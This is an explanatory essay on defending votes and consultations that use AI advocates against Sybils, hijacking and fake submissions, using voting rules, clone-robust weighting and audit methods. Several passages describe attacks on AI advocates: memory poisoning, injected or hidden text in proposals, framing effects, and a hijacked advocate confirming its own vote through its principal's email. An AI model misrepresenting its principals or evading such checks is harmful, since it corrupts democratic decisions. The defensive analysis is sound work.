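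Virtual votes don't work well when voters choose one of several options and the one with the most votes wins. Suppose a list of 1,000 voters has 210 Sybils, and the residents split 400 for plan A and 390 for plan B. If the Sybils support B, it wins with 600 votes. The town would need 600 virtual votes for the status quo to stop it. But then the Sybils could block a plan that all 790 residents supported by voting for the status quo, which would have 810 votes.

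Meir and colleagues show that a supermajority rule avoids this problem. The status quo stands unless one option wins more than a set share of all votes, and that share must be more than half. If voters rank the options, the winner must beat every other option with such a share of the votes in direct comparisons. Both versions have the same limit as a yes-or-no vote, 3σ + 2μ < 1.

If the decision is a number, such as a parking fee, the town can use the median, the value with half the votes above it and half below. Suppose 1,000 residents want fees spread evenly between $0 and $10, so the median is about $5. If 100 Sybils each ask for $1,000, the average rises to about $95, but the median rises only to about $5.50, because every two extra votes at one end move the median past just one resident's vote.

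Virtual votes can cancel the remaining shift. If the current fee is $2, the town adds 100 virtual votes at $2 and the median returns to about $5. The same limits apply, and a result is safe if it lies between the current fee and the residents' own median.

The median also removes the reward for exaggeration. A resident who wants a $3 fee has no reason to ask for $0, because the median doesn't change if both amounts are on the same side of it. These rules work only with votes or numbers, so written opinions require other methods.

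### Quadratic voting and the Schulze method

Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care about each question. Each person has a budget of credits, and casting *v* votes on one question costs *v*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit and ten votes cost 100, so someone who wants a large influence on one question has to give up a lot of influence on other questions.

The price can rise only if the organiser knows which votes belong to the same person. An attacker who splits ten votes among ten identities pays 1 credit for each, so the total cost falls from 100 credits to 10. With enough identities, every credit buys a full vote. Circle, a company that issues digital currency, shows that the cost collapses in the same way under any rule where each additional credit in one account adds less voting power than the last. If the organiser gives every account its own budget, the attacker also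 gets more credits. Gitcoin, which distributes grants for open-source software, considers the main limit on such systems to be a lack of reliable identities, rather than money or software.

Identity checks wouldn't fully protect quadratic voting, because real people can cooperate in the same way. The forum post *Quadratic Voting and Collusion* gives the example of two friends with $100 each who care about different causes. If each spends everything on their own cause, each cause gets 10 votes. If both split their money equally between the two causes, each cause gets about 14.

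The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, resists cloned options but not cloned voters. In the earlier example with 100 advocates and three statements, 38 ranked them A-B-C, 30 B-C-A and 32 C-A-B, and A won. If a supporter of C submitted many near-copies of it, and every advocate ranked the copies next to the original, neither C nor any of the copies would win.

But seven Sybils that rank the statements C-A-B would be enough. They raise C's victory over A from 62 votes to 69, while the chain of victories from A to C through B still scores 68. C now places above A, and above B for the same reason.

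Adding such voters to Habermolt might not take much work. Low and colleagues describe how people can connect agents they run themselves through the same software interface the platform's own agents use. A supermajority requirement would help in the three-statement example because no statement beats both of the others, so the group would not yet have an agreed statement.

### Rules that absorb AI errors

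Some voting rules give nearly the right result even when AI advocates often misread their principals. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested this in *Generative AI voting* (2026) with more than 50,000 simulated voters. They used data from US national elections and from a 2023 vote in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents chose which local projects to fund from a public budget. They gave a language model a description of each real voter, had it fill in a ballot, and compared its choices with the voter's, one pair of options at a time.

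The models matched people's choices 84.5% of the time in the two-option American elections, but less than 6% of the time on the much longer Aarau ballot. Their preferences stayed the same across ballot formats between 71% and 76% of the time, compared with 97% for people. Designers should therefore keep ballots simple when AI advocates fill them in.

The match fell by 18.1% when the model wasn't given the person's views on types of projects, but by only 3.5% when it wasn't given their political interests. This is another reason for an advocate to ask the person about the topic before it votes.

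The collective results matched much better than the individual ballots did. The usual method, which Majumdar and colleagues call utilitarian greedy, funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. The *method of equal shares* divides the budget equally among the voters. Each person's share can only go to projects they voted for, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it together. With this method and another proportional rule, the results from AI ballots matched the human results by 69.9% on average, 31.6% higher than with the greedy method.

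Part of this advantage comes from the number of winners. Equal shares tends to fund many cheap projects, which need little support and so still win when ballots change. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage fell to 22.8%. In Aarau, 84% of the winning projects would have won even if 80% of the voters had not voted.

The researchers also had the models vote for people who were likely to abstain. Of 252 voters, 126 had little interest in taking part. When AI voted for 94 of them, it restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the full result than when it voted for randomly chosen people. This supports the idea that advocates can make up for absence, but everyone in the test had answered detailed surveys, which real abstainers may not do. Most of the models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, were small or old, so current ones may do better on long ballots.

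The study tested errors, not attacks. Errors differ to some extent, so one advocate's mistake in favour of a project may cancel another's mistake against it. But an attacker makes every fake or hijacked vote support the same project, and can choose the project that needs the fewest extra votes to win.

Equal shares may even make this easier. Suppose a town divides $100,000 among 1,000 residents and 101 Sybils. Each voter controls about $91, so the Sybils together control about $9,170 and can fund any project up to that price without any resident's support. Under the greedy method, their 101 votes would help only if the project ranked high enough to be funded before the money ran out. Under equal shares, a cheap project needs little support, which protects the method against errors but also gives a small group of Sybils a guaranteed part of the budget.

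## Combining written opinions without counting copies

Many consultations collect text instead of votes. If a system measures support by how often a view appears, anyone can gain influence by submitting more text. The obvious remedy is to merge near-identical opinions so that copies add nothing. This would probably have removed most of the bots from the British vaping consultation, but if a thousand residents sent the same sentence, it would also count them as one. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the sentence contributes.

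### Evidence and preferences

Suppose 300 residents write that closing the street would cut the shops' sales by a fifth, and all of them read this in the same newspaper article. The town then has one piece of evidence about sales, and the letters add very little to it. But if the same 300 people write that they want the street to stay open, the town has 300 preferences and must count every one, even if the article was wrong. The town should correct a false claim before the vote, but it can't give people less weight because they believed it.

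Most submissions contain both evidence and a preference. The shopkeeper opposes the closure, which is a preference, and explains that she depends on deliveries, which is evidence from her own experience. If 50 shopkeepers each describe the same problem with their own deliveries, the town has 50 observations, even if the wording is identical.

The same distinction comes up in testing AI models. A benchmark combines a model's scores on many tasks, so adding near-copies of one task favours models that are good at it. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, therefore make similar tasks share their weight. They point out that a benchmark doesn't have to treat its tasks equally, whereas equal treatment of voters is essential in an election.

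### Many reports from one source

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) measured what happens when a system counts repeated reports as new evidence. A small language model estimated a fictional company's quarterly revenue from a short memo. The memo stated one part of the revenue, and the model had to calculate two others from a percentage and a growth rate. The memo's figures were slightly off from the true revenue, as a real source's might be. The model wrote up to 32 reports on the same memo, and a naive method combined them as if each had a separate source.

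The naive method produced a range that was supposed to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. Its coverage, the share of cases in which the range did contain the true revenue, fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with 32. Each extra report narrowed the range, even though no number of reports could correct an error in the memo itself.

Coverage was 0.400 with 16 reports from a single memo and 0.927 with 16 reports from 16 separate memos, so the number of reports did not cause the low coverage.

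A better method gives less weight to reports that share a source. Bara analyses a discount from Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, which multiplies the weight of each of *m* such reports by

1 / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)].

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for exact copies. The discount is exact if the errors are normally distributed, all reports are equally accurate, and every pair has the same correlation. Otherwise it is an approximation.

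If ρ = 0.7, 100 reports are worth 100 ÷ (1 + 0.7 × 99), or about 1.4, independent reports. Ten thousand would be worth about 1.43, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. The total is more than 1 because another reader of the same source may notice something an earlier reader missed.

The model's mistakes in reading the memos were also correlated. Bara estimated this correlation at 0.719, which implies a ρ of about 0.81 for the reports as a whole, so the 32 reports were worth about 1.2 independent ones. A method that allowed for the shared memo but not for the shared reading mistakes had coverage as low as 0.850. Allowing for both raised coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara added the second correction after seeing that the first was not enough, but estimated its size on separate data.

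The discount suits repeated reports but gives absurd results when applied to citizens. Suppose the town estimated ρ from how similar the residents' texts are. The 550 opponents of the closure mostly write about deliveries, so their ρ is 0.7, while the 450 supporters give more varied reasons and have a ρ of 0.2. The opponents would count as 1.4 people and the supporters as 5.0. The closure would pass even though more residents oppose it, because the opponents gave similar reasons.

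### Text cannot reveal its own origin

Even for evidence, the discount works only if the system knows which reports share a source. Bara proved that no method can always work this out from the reports alone.

The proof uses a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. There are two reports, each with a 70% chance of being right, and both are "yes". If the second is a copy of the first, the probability of yes is still 70%. If the two are independent, it is 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. The reports look the same in both cases, so a rule that receives only the reports must give the same probability in both. The best compromise is about 77%, which is off by about 7 percentage points in either case.

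The argument also applies to preferences, where the error can be much larger. A hundred identical letters against the closure should count as 1 if one person sent them from a hundred accounts, but as 100 if a hundred residents used a campaign's template.

Similar wording could still help identify copies if copies were usually worded alike and independent reports usually weren't. Bara tested a filter that converts each report's written explanation into numbers representing its meaning, then groups explanations with similar numbers. Each test used four reports, based on either one memo or four. Bara replaced the explanations with prepared texts, worded either alike or differently, and left the revenue estimates unchanged.

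The filter responded to style and almost not at all to origin. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Changing how similar two texts had to be before the filter grouped them didn't solve the problem. Bara looked at the two hardest cases, separate memos with similar explanations and a single memo with different explanations. At every setting, the filter either wrongly merged at least 84.6% of the pairs in the first case or wrongly separated at least 84.6% of the pairs in the second.

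These error rates don't predict what would happen in an ordinary consultation, because Bara used one small model on one artificial task and chose the wording to mislead the filter. But an attacker would also try to mislead the filter. Residents who support a campaign often send its template unchanged, while a language model can reword every fake letter, so the filter would remove the residents' letters and keep the fake ones.

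Bara recommends recording where each report came from. This is much better than guessing from the text, but it relies on people telling the truth about their sources. If independent evidence gets more weight, someone with a hundred versions of one report has a reason to invent a hundred sources. Reports with different recorded sources may also share an unrecorded cause, such as two surveys of the same few shops.

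### Honest advocates write alike

AI advocates make similarity even less useful as a sign of copying. On Habermolt, opinions that advocates wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview. The platform's own model does not seem to be the only cause. Low and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.747 among opinions from advocates that people ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, and 0.745 among those the platform's own advocates wrote from memory.

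Giving the advocates more information about their principals didn't seem to help either. If anything, advocates with longer memories wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15 across 772 opinions). People who provide long profiles may be a less varied group, so the correlation doesn't show that extra information makes opinions more alike. But a town can't assume that longer profiles will make its residents' opinions easier to tell apart.

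In the deliberation where 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, a filter that merged opinions with the same opening would have left 19. A filter that compared full texts might have kept more, but as the organiser makes it stricter to catch rewritten fakes, it will remove more real principals.

The similarity does matter when advocates make factual claims. If 900 of the town's 1,000 advocates write that the closure would be good for trade, the town may be reading one model's opinion 900 times. It should still count the advocates' votes in full, since each advocate represents a person, but it shouldn't treat their agreement about trade as 900 independent confirmations.

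### Making copies share their influence

A merging filter has to decide whether two texts are copies. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, avoid this decision with *clone-robust weighting*, in which texts share more of their weight the closer they are. The simplest version works like this:

1. The organiser chooses a way to measure the distance between texts, and a maximum distance beyond which two texts count as unrelated.
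2. The software picks a distance below the maximum and links every pair of texts that are at least that close.
3. Texts that are linked to each other and to exactly the same other texts form a class. A text that shares its links with no other is a class of its own. Every class gets the same weight and divides it equally among its members.
4. The software does this for all distances up to the maximum and averages the results.

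Every text keeps some weight, and a small change in wording changes the weights only slightly. If an attacker adds close variants of a text, the variants mostly take weight from each other and from nearby texts. Their total weight has a limit that doesn't depend on how many there are.

Berriaud and colleagues tested clone-robust weights on a simulated news feed of 26 posts, to which they added a campaign of 20 variants of one post. With equal weights, the campaign took up almost half the feed. With clone-robust weights, its share fell to about that of a few independent posts, but six similar posts from independent users also lost weight. The researchers concede that any defence based on distance will penalise a genuine grassroots movement if its posts look like those of a bot campaign. They also warn that attackers may place their texts just beyond the maximum distance.

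The method is meant for news feeds, where a post's weight is its chance of appearing. A voting platform could use it the same way to choose which opinions each advocate reads. An advocate that reads only five opinions may be swayed if Sybils wrote three of them. Clone-robust weights would make it harder for similar texts to fill several of the five places.

The same weights would be badly wrong as a measure of support. Suppose six residents send identical objections to the closure and four send unrelated letters in favour. The texts form five classes, each with 20% of the weight, so a 60% majority against the closure would be counted as 80% support for it.

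### Choosing the most typical answer

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes SecMAS, a rule that uses similarity in the opposite way, as a sign that an answer is honest. Several AI agents answer the same question, and SecMAS selects the answer closest to a large enough group of the others.

With *m* agents, of which at most *f* are malicious, SecMAS adds up each answer's similarity to its *m* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the answer with the highest total. With ten agents and *f* = 2, it compares each answer with its six nearest neighbours. Two malicious agents can give identical answers, but at least five of the six neighbours of each answer still come from honest agents.

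Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 500 tasks with known solutions, in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. When two agents in a group of ten were malicious, attacks on SecMAS almost never succeeded, while the best attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against some other rules. SecMAS still did well with three malicious agents in ten. It became vulnerable when the researchers set *f* to 1 but two agents were malicious. Setting *f* too high barely reduced accuracy, so they recommend setting it to *m*/2 − 1, which is 4 in a group of ten.

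The rule needs an honest majority because an attacker can make malicious answers as similar to each other as necessary. Once these outnumber the honest answers, they have enough close neighbours to win. In the British consultation, bots outnumbered valid respondents by more than three to one, so an open consultation can't rely on an honest majority and still needs identity checks if it uses SecMAS.

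The guarantee also assumes that honest answers cluster around a correct one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold otherwise. A question about preferences has no correct answer, and someone whose text is unlike the others may just have different needs.

Suppose ten residents write proposals for spending a small budget. Seven want more parking, and three, who are blind, want a safer crossing. Proposals for the same thing have a similarity of 0.9, and proposals for different things have a similarity of 0.5. With *f* = 2, a parking proposal scores 6 × 0.9, or 5.4, while a crossing proposal scores 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5, or 3.8. SecMAS selects a parking proposal and discards the crossing proposals, just as it would if the three residents were attackers. Parking would also win a majority vote, but the tally would still show that three people wanted the crossing. A mediator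 might find a plan that included both.

SecMAS can even select a minority's answer. Suppose six residents oppose the street closure for different reasons, and their texts have a similarity of 0.6 to each other. Four residents support it using a shared template, and their texts have a similarity of 0.95. The similarity between the two sides is 0.5. With *f* = 2, an opponent's text scores 5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.5, and a supporter's scores 3 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.35. The four supporters win because they wrote alike, whereas a merging filter would have counted them as one person.

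### Text for the options, people for the weights

Since written opinions can't show how many people support them, the town should use them to find the options and the reasons for each, and let verified people decide how much weight each option gets. Wu recommends a similar division for evidence, in which a language model interprets each source separately and fixed arithmetic combines the interpretations.

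For the street closure, the town could ask everyone to write a paragraph, then have a model list the distinct proposals and reasons. Merging is useful at this stage because it saves people from reading the same point about delivery access 300 times. If the model merges two different reasons, no one loses a vote, and residents can ask for the missing reason to be put back. The town then puts the proposals on a ballot with the status quo, and each verified resident casts one vote, in person or through an advocate.

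If the town also publishes how many people gave each reason, it should count verified residents, not texts. Fake participants can then add an argument to the list but can't make it look popular. The town can then also accept text from people who have no vote, such as a delivery driver from another town who may know more than most residents about when vans need to reach the shops.

Written submissions still influence the outcome under this arrangement because they determine what people can vote on. If a proposal reaches the ballot once 50 submissions mention it, an attacker can write the 50 submissions. The threshold also becomes easier to meet as a consultation grows, since 50 is a much smaller share of 100,000 submissions than of 1,000. Wu describes a similar effect in systems that add up evidence from many sources and compare the total with a fixed threshold. The town could instead require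 20 verified residents to support a proposal before it goes on the ballot, which would give a rare but serious idea the same chance however many other submissions come in.

Habermolt already divides the work in much this way, with advocates both writing and ranking the statements. It would need identity checks before the rankings could be trusted as weights.

The platform's results also suggest that participants should help write the options. When one model wrote 15 candidates for the advocates to rank, the winner beat an ordinary single-model summary in 24% of one judge's clear verdicts and 36% of the other's. The corresponding figures for Habermolt's procedure were 62% and 93%. The comparison by Low and colleagues isn't entirely fair, because Habermolt's advocates had weeks to add and rank statements, while the 15 candidates came from a single run.

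However, Habermolt's winning statements were rather vague. On a scale from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy, the two judges gave them averages of 2.2 and 1.5. Statements from a single model told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues suggest that a model could rewrite the winning statement more specifically. If the decision is binding, the town would have to vote again on the new version, because the rewrite could turn a promise of "access for deliveries" into a two-hour window when the shopkeeper's supplier never comes.

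## Checking a result before accepting it

Suppose the platform reports that the town has voted 550 to 450 to keep the street open to cars. Either most residents want this, or someone who wanted the street open has corrupted the vote. Before accepting the result, the council can work out how many false votes the attacker would have needed and look for them.

### How many false votes would have been enough

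If a majority really supported the closure, at least 51 of the votes against it came from hijacked advocates, or at least 101 came from Sybils. We get these numbers by working backwards from the reported count, using the earlier vote arithmetic.

Narrow results are much harder to confirm. If the closure passes by 501 to 499, a single hijacked advocate could have decided it. To have a 95% chance of finding that one advocate, the town would have to ask 950 of its 1,000 residents.

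Virtual votes for the status quo make the check easier. With 102 of them, the closure needs 552 cast votes to pass. If it passes when at most 500 residents support it, at least 52 of the cast votes are false, and a modest sample will probably include one.

The calculation is harder when advocates rank several statements. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (2021) defines the margin of victory as the smallest number of votes that would have to change to alter the winners. Computing it for the Schulze method is NP-hard, so no known procedure is fast in every large case. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) proves that a closely related problem is manageable when there are few candidates, so a short list of statements helps.

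If one statement beats every other in direct comparisons, an audit only has to confirm those victories, as Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2023) show in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections*. The narrowest victory gives a safe minimum for the number of rankings an attacker must have changed to affect the result. If the winner beat its closest rival by 40 votes, that minimum is 20.

Even a result based on a very large number of votes can depend on a few of them. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. The method estimates how much each vote affects the ranking, removes the most influential ones and recalculates. It can miss some fragile results,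 but any change it finds is real because the ranking has been recalculated without those votes. It also gives the organiser a list of votes to examine first.

### Asking a random sample of participants

The town should draw its sample from the list of votes rather than from its register of residents, which shouldn't contain any Sybils. To find silenced advocates, it also needs a sample of residents with no recorded vote.

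Whoever draws the names should fix the list before the draw and let anyone verify the selection. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) recommends rolling dice to get a starting number for a public random-number program. Observers can then run the program themselves and get the same names.

The town must reach these people through a channel that their advocates do not control. Some AI agents can read and answer their principal's email, so a hijacked advocate could confirm its own vote. A letter or a visit avoids this. The town needs to find out whether the person exists, whether they took part, and how they wanted to vote. It should ask how they wanted to vote before revealing how the advocate voted, since some people will agree with whatever they are told.

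If a share *f* of the votes is false, a random sample of *n* people has a (1 − *f*)^*n* chance of missing them all. If 51 of 1,000 advocates are hijacked, *f* is 5.1%. Asking 58 people then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one victim, because 0.949^58 is about 4.8%.

| False votes | All votes | People to ask for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 101 Sybils added to 1,000 real votes | 1,101 | 32 |
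| 51 hijacked advocates | 1,000 | 58 |
| 6 hijacked advocates | 1,000 | 498 |

The formula allows the same person to be picked twice. If the town avoids repeats, the numbers fall to 31, 56 and 393. The last row applies to the closer split of 505 to 495.

These figures hold only if everyone replies. If 60% do, the town has to write to 97 people instead of 58, provided that victims of hijacking reply as often as everyone else. Sybils don't meet that condition, because a letter to a person who doesn't exist gets either no reply or one from the attacker. The town should therefore visit people who don't reply rather than replace them with people who are easier to reach. *Human Capital*, a US report on personnel surveys, cites federal guidelines that call for an analysis of the missing replies whenever fewer than 80% of a sample respond.

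People also forget, and an advocate may have joined the vote without consulting its principal, so "I don't remember taking part" is not evidence of an attack. Asking how the person wanted to vote still helps. If one reply in five is unusable even then, 121 letters are needed instead of 97.

False alarms can occur when participants change their minds or their advocates make mistakes, because both look like hijackings. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested six small, older models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals. Even in one of the better results, predicting which of Lula's policies left-wing participants chose, accuracy was at least 80%, so up to a fifth of the predictions may have been wrong.

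Suppose that, without any attack, 5% of the town's advocates voted differently from what their principals now want. A sample of 58 would contain about three such votes, with a 95% chance of at least one. One wrong vote is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the town should look at which side the wrong votes helped. Changed minds and honest errors can favour either side, but an attacker's false votes all favour the same one. If honest errors also heavily favour one side, the result may be wrong even though nobody attacked it.

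### When to enlarge the sample

A *risk-limiting audit* is a method from ordinary elections for deciding when a sample of ballots is large enough. Officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine's record of them and continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported result is wrong.

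Lindeman and Stark give a simple rule for a risk limit of 10%. If the only errors are votes recorded for the wrong side, the audit can stop when

*n* ≥ (4.8 + 7*o* − 6.16*u*) / *m*.

Here *n* is the number of votes checked, *m* is the reported margin divided by all votes cast, *o* is the number of checked votes that wrongly went to the winner, and *u* is the number that wrongly went to the loser.

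In the town, *m* is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%. If the first 48 people all confirm their votes, the audit can stop. If one of them wanted the closure but has a recorded vote against it, the town must check 118 people in total, and a second such error raises the total to 188. Each error in the other direction lowers the total by about 62.

Merced County, California, used this method in November 2011. Before the draw, the auditors published a computer's reading of all 7,120 ballots so that nobody could alter it later. Four people each supplied two digits of the starting number. The auditors then checked 198 ballots by hand, and all of them matched. This was enough to confirm the mayoral race, even though the margin was only 2.7%.

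AI advocates probably make more errors than ballot scanners, and the rule works badly when errors favour the winner. At a 10% margin, each such error adds 70 people to the required sample. If more than about one advocate in 70 wrongly voted for the winning side, with no errors the other way, the required sample would tend to grow faster than the town could check people. The town would probably end up asking everyone, even though 5.1% of advocates would have to make this error to change the result. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

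The method also needs a reliable record of what voters wanted, which in an election is the paper ballot each voter marked. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater". When an advocate votes, the only record of what the principal wanted is what the principal tells the auditor later. The town should therefore start the audit as soon as voting closes. It could also ask principals to write down their views beforehand and keep the notes where the advocate can't change them.

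### Audits of public comments

No platform of AI advocates seems to have published an audit like this. The closest example is from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines US federal agencies for Congress. GAO (2019) announced in June that it was emailing more than 10,000 people to ask whether they had sent the comments filed under their names on proposed regulations.

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) reported survey results for ten agencies. Depending on the agency, 48–87% of people confirmed their comments, and 5–30% said they had not made them. The estimates had margins of error of up to nine percentage points. GAO could survey only people whose comments included an email address, and at eight of the agencies most comments had none.

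Some people also forget whether they submitted a comment. In GAO's *Public Comments In Federal Rulemaking* (2021), Seto Bagdoyan, who directed the work, says that 63% of those who answered about comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, confirmed their comments, 24% denied them and about 13% couldn't remember. Bagdoyan attributes the forgetting to the time that had passed. The survey covered comments from 2013 to 2017, so some were several years old.

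The agencies were not very concerned, because the law requires them to consider a comment's content rather than its sender. They also feared that checking identities would discourage people from commenting. Their position is reasonable for a consultation but not for a vote.

A count of denials is not enough to estimate how many comments are fake. According to Benton Institute's *Millions of People Post Comments on Federal Regulations. Many Are Fake*, the *Wall Street Journal* sent surveys to nearly a million people, and nearly 7,800 replied that comments in their names were fake. That is less than 1% of those contacted, but the share among those who replied could be much higher. The South Coast regulator's sample had the same problem, with only five replies.

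### Why waiting for complaints fails

If an organiser saves the cost of a sample by publishing the votes and waiting for complaints, fake and hijacked votes can go unreported. A Sybil has no principal who could complain, and someone who sold a credential has no reason to. Victims of hijacking might complain if they noticed, but principals rarely intervene (8 of 91 did on Habermolt).

If the same share of the town's principals corrected their advocates, four or five of the 51 victims would do so, along with more than 80 people whose advocates had not been hijacked. The organiser would have to spot the attack among these routine edits. Low and colleagues point out that Habermolt cannot distinguish correcting a mistake from a change of mind. They suggest asking people which it is when they edit, and an auditor could ask the same question.

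The few corrections with a recorded reason mostly concerned emphasis. People softened absolute claims, added positions the advocate had left out, or asked for simpler language. In one case, the advocate conceded the user's point about history but kept the conclusion the user objected to, and the user gave up. About half of these corrections followed a one-off reminder about actions that seemed especially likely to be wrong, so people would probably make fewer without prompting.

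Habermolt also sends each user a weekly email about something their advocate has done. A language model checks every action the user hasn't reviewed against the stored memory of that user and scores how likely the action is to misrepresent them. The action with the highest score becomes the email's headline, with a link to the page where the user can change it.

The email can catch ordinary mistakes, but the model that picks the headline relies on the same memory as the advocate. If an attacker has planted a false line in the shopkeeper's memory, a vote based on that line will look correct. If the memory contains nothing about the street, the model has nothing to compare the vote with. The model may also share the advocate's default opinions or respond to the same injected text. Even if it judged every action perfectly, the organiser could not estimate how many votes are wrong, because the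 model picks the most suspicious action rather than a random one. The email might also arrive after the vote has closed.

Low and Duys found that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing their views. They argue that nobody checks an advocate when the outcome won't change anything, so a binding vote might get more attention. The town still can't assume that people who don't respond agree.

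### Rewording the proposal

Checking votes against a sample of people can show that the votes are wrong, but not necessarily why. Rerunning the advocates on a neutral version of the proposal tests whether the original text influenced them. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall recommends a similar check that would warn individual users if small changes in wording reversed an AI's recommendation.

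Wording can greatly change how AI models vote. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models an imaginary vote in which everyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough people choose B. The models chose B 4.3% of the time when the wording emphasised that A was safe, and 68.8% of the time when it emphasised that everyone would survive if most people chose B.

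Unlike the first version, the second doesn't say what happens in a tie, but this can hardly explain such a large difference. The models also weren't representing anyone, so an advocate with clear instructions would probably change its vote less often. *FlockVote* (2025) found a smaller but still substantial effect in a simulated US election, where minor edits to a prompt moved support for the Democrats from 36.2% to 58.6%.

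To run the test, the town needs saved copies of each advocate's memory and of everything the advocate read. It should first rerun the original proposal several times, because models can give different answers to the same text. If the reruns change about 10 votes but the neutral version moves 60 towards the closure, the wording probably decided the result. The town can then ask the people those 60 advocates represent how they wanted to vote.

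A person should type the neutral version from the visible text so that nothing hidden is carried over, and both sides should approve it. A language model can help find slanted passages. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) used models to label whether proposals in online organisations steered readers towards a particular vote. The paper treats the label as a sign of slanted text, not as evidence that the text persuaded anyone.

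This test can miss an attack through an advocate's memory or model, because both versions of the proposal would go through the same corrupted system.

### Recounting without each group

The town can look for attacks on a particular model by recounting the votes without each model family in turn. One supplier may serve enough residents to decide the vote, and families can react very differently to the same text. In Wang and Zhang's experiment, Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from choosing it 25% of the time to only 35%. The town can also recount without the participants who enrolled through each route in turn, such as the app, the letter or the desk at the town hall.

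Suppose the closure passes by 501 votes to 499. The 300 advocates that use one model family vote 200 to 100 in favour, and the other 700 vote 399 to 301 against, so the closure would fail without the first group.

The recount shows where to look, but it doesn't prove an attack, because people who use the same model may have similar opinions, and older residents may prefer the desk to the app. Removing the group's votes permanently would also silence 300 people. If all 51 hijacked advocates are in that group, they make up 17% of it, and asking 17 of its members gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. With many groups, a few will look unusual by chance, so the town should investigate a group before drawing any conclusion from the recount.

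### Comparing advocates with people who vote directly

Another test is to invite a random group of residents to vote in person, without seeing how their advocates voted. These votes should replace the advocates' votes in the final count, so the residents have a reason to take the question seriously.

Comparing each person's vote with their own advocate's vote works better than comparing the group's overall result with the town's, which is too imprecise. With 200 people, the share in favour can easily differ from the whole town's by six percentage points through chance alone, while 51 hijackings shift it by only about five. About 10 of the 200 people would have a hijacked advocate, and those advocates' votes would all be wrong in the same direction. If another 5% of the advocates erred in random directions, their errors would typically favour one side by only about three votes.

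People who spend an evening thinking about the street may change their minds, so some disagreement with their advocates is normal. The town could ask for their views before and after they read the arguments.

If the advocates are too unreliable for this comparison, the town can ignore their votes and use only what people say directly. Lindeman and Stark describe an audit of this kind, which needs about 480 checks on average if the winner has 55% of the vote, compared with 48 in the other method. In a town of 1,000, asking everyone might be simpler.

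### What to do when a test fails

Before the vote, the town should decide what counts as a failed test and what will happen if there is one. Otherwise, an organiser who dislikes the result could keep adding tests until one fails.

A delay makes sense when the cause is clear and the town can fix it. If someone hid text in the proposal, the town can publish a clean version, rerun the advocates and ask principals whose advocates changed sides to confirm their votes. If the problem was a false line in an advocate's memory, the town should also check that advocate's other votes. On Habermolt, correcting the memory affects only future contributions. The delay needs a fixed end because the street stays open to cars in the meantime, so opponents of the closure would benefit from an indefinite delay.

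If the sample reveals false votes but the town can't identify the rest, the town should hold a direct vote by letter, without advocates. Deleting only the false votes in the sample would leave nearly all of them in the count, because three Sybils in a sample of 32 suggest about 100 among the 1,101 votes. A direct vote serves the same purpose as a full hand count. It is also the best option when the margin is too small for a sample to confirm the result. Fewer people may take part, so the town should allow enough time and help those who need it.

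If the town can't hold a direct vote before the decision is due, it can keep the status quo for now. This is acceptable for the street closure, but not for the dangerous crossing that blind residents use, where the town should at least install temporary signals. In both cases, the town should set a date for a new vote. Otherwise, registering Sybils that are easy to detect would again help defenders of the status quo.
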